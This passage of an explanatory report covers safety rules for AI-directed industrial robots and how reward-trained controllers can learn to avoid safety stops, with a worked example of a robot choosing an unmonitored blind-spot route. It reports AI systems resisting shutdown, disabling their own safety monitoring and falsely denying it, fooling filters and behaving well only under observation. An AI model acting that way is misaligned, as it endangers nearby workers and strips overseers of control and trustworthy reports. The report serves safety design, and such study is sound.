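The new standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is unfinished and was a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a components company in the working group, says development started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The ISO standard will cover only industrial settings. Until it is published, manufacturers have to piece together requirements from standards written for other machines.

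### EU rules on learned models and changed software

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data are kept for one year to show compliance to an authority.

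Its definitions don't explain "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about the term. Read narrowly, it covers only models that keep learning during use, while a broader reading includes any behaviour that came from machine learning, even if the model stays fixed until the next update. The packing cell's model changes only when engineers retrain it, so only the broader reading would cover it.

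An outside body has to assess a self-evolving system only if the system uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The model that picks up bags does not need this assessment if a separate controller with fixed rules stops the robot. A learned system that detects people and triggers the stop does need it if the system counts as self-evolving.

Another requirement applies more directly to the engineer who raises a limit. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the control system must not allow changes to settings or rules, by the machine or by operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. "Operator" covers anyone who installs, adjusts or maintains the machine, so it probably includes an engineer tuning a robot on site. This requirement goes further than ISO 14119, whose definition of defeat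 seems to leave out changes to software.

The rules on operating modes raise a problem specific to robots directed by cameras. One of the four conditions described earlier for work with a guard open is that nobody can set off a dangerous movement by acting on the machine's sensors. When a learned model directs the robot, a hand or a box in front of the camera can change what the arm does next. Read literally, the condition seems to rule out running the model with the guard open, even at low speed with an enabling device. The manufacturer would then have to make the person's work area safe by other means. Remote control by a person avoids this problem, but the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or prevent the start.

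An unplanned model update that increases a risk is a substantial modification only if it also requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. An update that makes staff open the door ten times as often could fail to meet this test and still greatly increase the incentive to defeat the interlock. If the manufacturer planned the update, the original risk assessment must cover the foreseeable hazards of the machine's intended evolution.

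The Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a company that builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The Siemens team practised in a mock cell in a laboratory before moving to the factory. A team that does this under the new rules could start outside the Regulation and end up with all of a manufacturer's duties, and it would have to drop any habit of working with the door open that it had formed in the laboratory.

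The EU's AI Act originally added its own requirements for high-risk AI to these. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that since 27 July 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's technical duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them.

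The same law narrows what the AI Act treats as a safety component. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) excludes AI used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether the packing model is excluded could depend on the door interlock. A bad movement spoils a box when the interlock is working, but could break someone's arm if the interlock has been defeated. A manufacturer who classifies the model as harmless because the fence will contain the robot is assuming that nobody will defeat the interlock.

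## Whether the procedure can be applied to the AI that directs the robot

Training can lead a learned controller to favour actions that avoid safety stops, even though it does not tire of waiting at a door as an operator might. ISO's definition of defeat was written for people who bypass interlocks with tape or spare actuator tongues, and it does not fit a model that finds its own way around a scanner. A designer can still ask what the model would gain if the safeguard were out of action, just as they would for an operator.

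### What an incentive means for a learned controller

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its choices to increase the total. If the reward counts packed boxes, a stop lowers the total because the robot packs nothing while stopped. The robot stops because someone is near the arm, but that has no effect on the total unless the designer includes it in the reward. Training therefore favours any action that leads to fewer stops.

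*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two forms of this incentive. An agent may steer towards situations where overrides restrict it less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Or it may choose behaviour that does not trigger the override, such as appearing harmless to a supervisor.

The packing model at Siemens learned from demonstrations, so its training did not have to include a reward for output. Engineers can still introduce an incentive through the demonstrations they choose. If they keep the fastest ones and discard those that a safety stop interrupted, the rest will over-represent movements that avoid stops. A language model that plans a robot's work can get a similar incentive from instructions that specify only output, such as "empty the bin by noon".

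### A packing robot with two routes

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each packed box and loses 0.01 points per second. It can carry a bag by either of two routes. The first takes 10 seconds and crosses an area monitored by a scanner, which stops the arm for 30 seconds if a person is there. The second takes 14 seconds and passes through a blind spot, where the arm keeps moving even if the person is close to it. If a person is present on a share p of trips, the average rewards per trip are:

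monitored route = 1 − 0.10 − 0.30p = 0.90 − 0.30p

blind spot = 1 − 0.14 = 0.86

The route through the blind spot scores better once p exceeds about 13%. An operator might not bother with a gain of 2%, but an algorithm that maximises reward favours even a small gain. It also needs no information about the scanner's purpose, since it only has to try both routes and repeat the better one.

The table shows the effect of changing the reward when a person is present on 20% of trips.

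| Reward | Monitored route | Blind spot | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and time only | 0.84 | 0.86 | blind spot |
| Extra penalty of 0.20 per stop | 0.80 | 0.86 | blind spot |
| Time spent stopped does not count | 0.90 | 0.86 | monitored |
| Penalty of 1 for moving near a person unmonitored | 0.84 | 0.66 | monitored |

A designer might add a penalty for each stop to teach the robot to keep away from people, but here the penalty increases the incentive to use the blind spot. If stopped time is left out of the reward calculation, a stop no longer lowers the reward. The last change builds the purpose of the stop into the reward, but it only works if the training system can detect people the scanner can't. A simulation can do this because it contains everyone's position.

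Compensating the robot too much for stops gives it a reason to cause them. If each stop earned it credit for 35 seconds instead of 30, a trip with a stop would be worth 0.95, more than a trip without one. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case, an agent that receives negative rewards everywhere except in shutdown. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but useless. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defines the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

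### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

A designer can also change how the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it fetch boxes.

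Their solution treats the interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than as part of the task. Whether the agent learns from that change depends on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. The related Sarsa algorithm uses the action that actually follows, including a forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa needs a small modification to do the same.

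The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations that the agent can keep revisiting. It also requires that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect during learning, because the agent could otherwise never explore the situations they keep it from reaching. The failure rate can shrink towards zero over time. But a safety stop has to work every time from the first day when people are nearby, so this kind of training belongs in a simulation or an empty cell.

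Langlois and Everitt tested several algorithms in a small grid world where the agent could disable its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or the modified Sarsa did not disable it. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa did, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and keeps those that score best. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before letting it act. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that did the task properly in the simulation but, outside it, exploited a flaw in the reward.

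The algorithms that left the off switch alone ignored anything that altered their actions, so they also walked over a bottle of whisky that made their later moves partly random. A robot arm trained to ignore interruptions would have no incentive to block the scanner, but it would also have no incentive to stay away from people to avoid stops. It might then stop so often that the staff would have a reason to defeat the scanner themselves.

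It is unclear how far these results apply to current robot models, which are large neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient, a common method of this kind, as not safely interruptible without modification. When one controller directs several robots, interruptions may also change the joint behaviour they learn, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

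### Utility indifference

Leaving stopped time out of the packing robot's score is a simple form of utility indifference, which compensates an agent for any reward it loses through an intervention. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the general problem with a robot at a concert. The robot's first task is to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and it later earns rewards for serving people who wear one. Staff check only 1% of visitors' ages. The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

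Their remedy is a one-off corrective reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the robot could still have received under its old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects to receive under the new one. Subtracting V(R′) cancels any benefit from preparing for the new reward, so extra wristbands no longer increase the robot's total. The designer doesn't need to understand either reward fully, but the method assumes that the robot has an accurate model of its surroundings.

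Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction is unstable. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it, so it has no incentive to keep it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises another objection. If the compensation is based on what the agent expects after reaching the place where someone can press the button, the agent may still gain by avoiding that place. The paper suggests basing the compensation instead on what the agent would have earned by avoiding shutdown altogether.

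An indifferent agent may also bypass a safeguard for an unrelated reason. If the packing robot's blind-spot route took 8 seconds instead of 14, the robot would earn 0.92 on it, compared with 0.90 on the monitored route when stopped time is not counted. The robot would then pass close to people because that route was shorter. The penalty for moving near a person unmonitored would still deter this by reducing the 0.92 to 0.72.

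### The off-switch game

Indifference only removes a reason to resist being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions that give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait for a decision, or switch itself off. It aims to benefit the person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

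Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always makes the right decision, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they stop every harmful action. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot also considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

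People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly in a share e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 5%. Making the robot less certain raises the limit, but a very uncertain robot is of little use, so designers have to balance the two. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for balance.

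The result also depends on the stop giving the robot information about its action. If stops happened at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other options. The game is a good model of an emergency stop pressed by someone who has just seen the arm crush a box, but not of a scanner stop caused by a reflection. Reducing false stops, which the procedure already recommends for the sake of staff, would also strengthen the argument for this kind of robot to leave its safeguards alone.

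In the basic game, waiting has no penalty and the decision happens only once. On a packing line, waiting takes time, and in the first example the robot would act at once if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide. Later work has mostly refined the model. For example, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the person has no incentive to lie to the robot.

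### Thornley's conditions and proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has asked which agents would try to prevent their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions in Thornley's argument:

- the agent's preferences between two options do not depend on what else is available
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
- it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome
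- moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it
- it plans by working backwards from its last decision
- it is indifferent to whether anyone has manipulated its shutdown button, apart from the results

Such an agent chooses by comparing final results, so it will prevent shutdown if it can achieve more by staying on. The last assumption is the easiest for a robot's designer to change. The designer can add a penalty for unmonitored movement near a person, so that the reward depends on how the robot avoided the stop as well as on how many boxes it packed.

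Thornley later proposed, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Suppose a robot will pack 100 boxes if someone shuts it down at noon and 200 if it runs until evening, and each is equally likely. If it blocks the shutdown button, it will pack one box fewer but is guaranteed to run until evening. An ordinary agent compares an average of 150 boxes with a certain 199 and blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares 100 boxes with 99 for the case where it stops at noon, and 200 with 199 for the case where it runs until evening, so it leaves the button alone.

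In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still doing well in each. A packing cell is much more complicated than a grid world. The proposal is also about shutdown, but most safety stops are pauses after which the robot carries on, so a designer would have to decide whether a pause changes the length of a run. If the robot in the example could block the button without doing any worse at its task, it would have no reason to leave the button alone.

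Researchers also disagree more generally about whether agents tend to resist shutdown. Some of the best-known arguments infer this tendency from what would be optimal under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such results reveal little about how an agent with a particular goal will behave. The designer of a packing cell can largely avoid this dispute by examining the robot's actual reward and instructions.

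### What software agents have done

Most of the evidence that AI works around restrictions comes from software agents. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that deliberately bypassed a security scanner. In September, Anthropic reported that its models had taken misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises, though they never pursued anything beyond the exercises.

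In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one had then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases seem to go further than those in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR. As of mid-2026, none of the incidents in the catalogue involved effective steps to disable a monitor.

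Newer models can behave better than older ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model in a large simulation. But *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one of the two October agents ran on Astra, so better average behaviour did not prevent this case.

A flawed reward may also affect behaviour beyond the task it was written for. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in training also sabotaged safety tools. If robot models behave similarly, a robot that learns to exploit the blind spot might also become less reliable around other safeguards.

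### What robots have done

There is much less evidence on robots. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model directing a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With so few physical trials, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

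The robot dog's shutdown function was in software that the model could change, whereas a factory cell has a separate safety controller. There seems to be no published case of a learned model defeating such a controller on an industrial robot. This is encouraging, but few industrial robots are directed by learned models, so there has been little opportunity for this to happen.

### From task analysis to a review of goals and rewards

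For a model, the assessor reviews every reward, instruction and target instead of a task list, checking how a stop affects each one and whether the reward includes the stop's purpose. The two yes/no questions in the IFA matrix also work well for a model. For example, if the only way to empty a bin by noon is to send the arm through an occupied area, the instruction to do so should be rated "high" without any need to examine the model.

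OpenAI's experience supports asking whether the task is possible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), its agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time and computation to use. A review of a robot's goals should therefore cover what happens when the job can't be done and how long the model may keep trying.

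The review can also be more precise than an assessment of people, because an engineer can test the model in ways that are impossible with a lathe operator. The engineer can run the same model in simulation with stops switched on and off, measure the difference in reward, then change the reward and repeat the test.

The comparison fails when the designer has to list what the model might do. A setter usually knows a few ways to defeat a switch, but an agent can try many during training, and Langlois and Everitt trained theirs for up to 100 million steps. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions. A model directing a robot might learn to fool a similar filter on its commands, and no list of tasks would reveal this. Asking the model what it would gain is a poor substitute for testing, since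 one of OpenAI's agents gave a false account of something it had already done.

### Permitted ways to finish or ask for help

A model, like a setter at a closed door, needs a permitted way to deal with an obstacle, such as putting down the bag, reporting failure or calling an operator. These options have to score better than a bypass. Suppose the packing robot could fold boxes elsewhere while someone stands in the monitored area, cutting the time lost to each stop from 30 seconds to 10. With a person present on 20% of trips, the monitored route would score 0.88, and the blind spot would no longer be worth using.

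This has the same weakness as a faster restart for people. If a person were present on more than 40% of trips, the blind spot would again score better. It also addresses only the incentive, not how much harm a faulty planner could do under a less restrictive safeguard.

Asking for approval works like the waiting option in the off-switch game. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, recommends human approval for consequential actions. But a model that earns full credit for every request may ask about everything, and an operator who receives 200 requests per shift will start approving them without checking. Overuse then turns approval into a bypass, as it can with a special mode.

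### Authentication, isolation and monitoring

For a model, the equivalent of a coded actuator is a safety channel that accepts only authenticated commands. Orseau and Armstrong similarly mention a digitally signed message as a way to trigger an interruption. A restart or a change to a speed limit should need a signature that the model can't produce.

The standard's coding levels don't show how strong a code must be against a program. A program that can make 100 attempts per second could try 1,001 variations, enough to count as high coding, in about ten seconds. Cryptographic keys have far too many possible values to try this way, but a model that can read the file where a key is stored could use that key, just as a worker could use a spare tongue left in an open drawer.

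Concealment is the measure that carries over least well to an AI. A cover over a switch stops a person who can't reach behind it, but hiding a setting or leaving it out of the instructions does little against a model that can read the manual, the source code or the wiring diagram. Designers should assume that the model knows how the safeguard works. Isolation still protects the safeguard, because an isolated model has no connection through which it could change the safety controller. But isolation doesn't help with the blind spot, which the robot can use without changing anything.

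Just as an actuator can be fixed permanently, the code that calculates rewards and records stops should be kept outside the model's control. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward is easy to lose because the agent has no reason to keep it, and a model that could change the code might get the most reward by changing its own score.

Status monitoring is the closest match. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A door monitor likewise stops the machine when the signal does not change as it should. But checking one action at a time can miss a bypass built from steps that each look harmless, so OpenAI now monitors whole sequences of actions. On the packing robot, a monitor could compare the arm's routes with people's positions over a shift and reveal that the arm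 uses the blind spot mainly when someone is nearby.

A monitor can give the model an incentive to avoid being flagged. The model loses reward when the task is ended, so if the monitor's results are used in training, it may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the bypass. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy did something similar by behaving well only in the supervisor's simulation. Engineers should keep at least one monitor whose results they never use for training.

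### Whether "motive" is the right word

Some researchers describe these systems in terms of motives. Anthropic writes that in agentic misalignment a model "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. One argument for describing them this way is that it helps predict their behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot would have a reason to disable its off switch even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal while it is off.

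Others think the word is misleading. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published an attempt to replicate Palisade's earlier software tests and reports that Google DeepMind researchers attributed the results to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents in its October cases were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. In both cases, the agents had treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards.

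The difference affects the remedy, because clearer instructions should largely solve the problem if ambiguity is the cause. Schlatter and colleagues did find that behaviour depended on the wording, but some models interfered even when the instruction was explicit, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This interference doesn't establish a desire to survive, since training that strongly rewards finishing tasks could produce the same result.

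"Incentive" is a better word than "motive" for a robot's designer to use. Langlois and Everitt define it by how a learning algorithm's choices respond to an override, without claiming anything about what the agent wants or feels. The packing robot takes the blind-spot route when a person is present on more than 13% of trips and the monitored route when the share is lower. A designer can find this out without deciding whether the robot has a motive.
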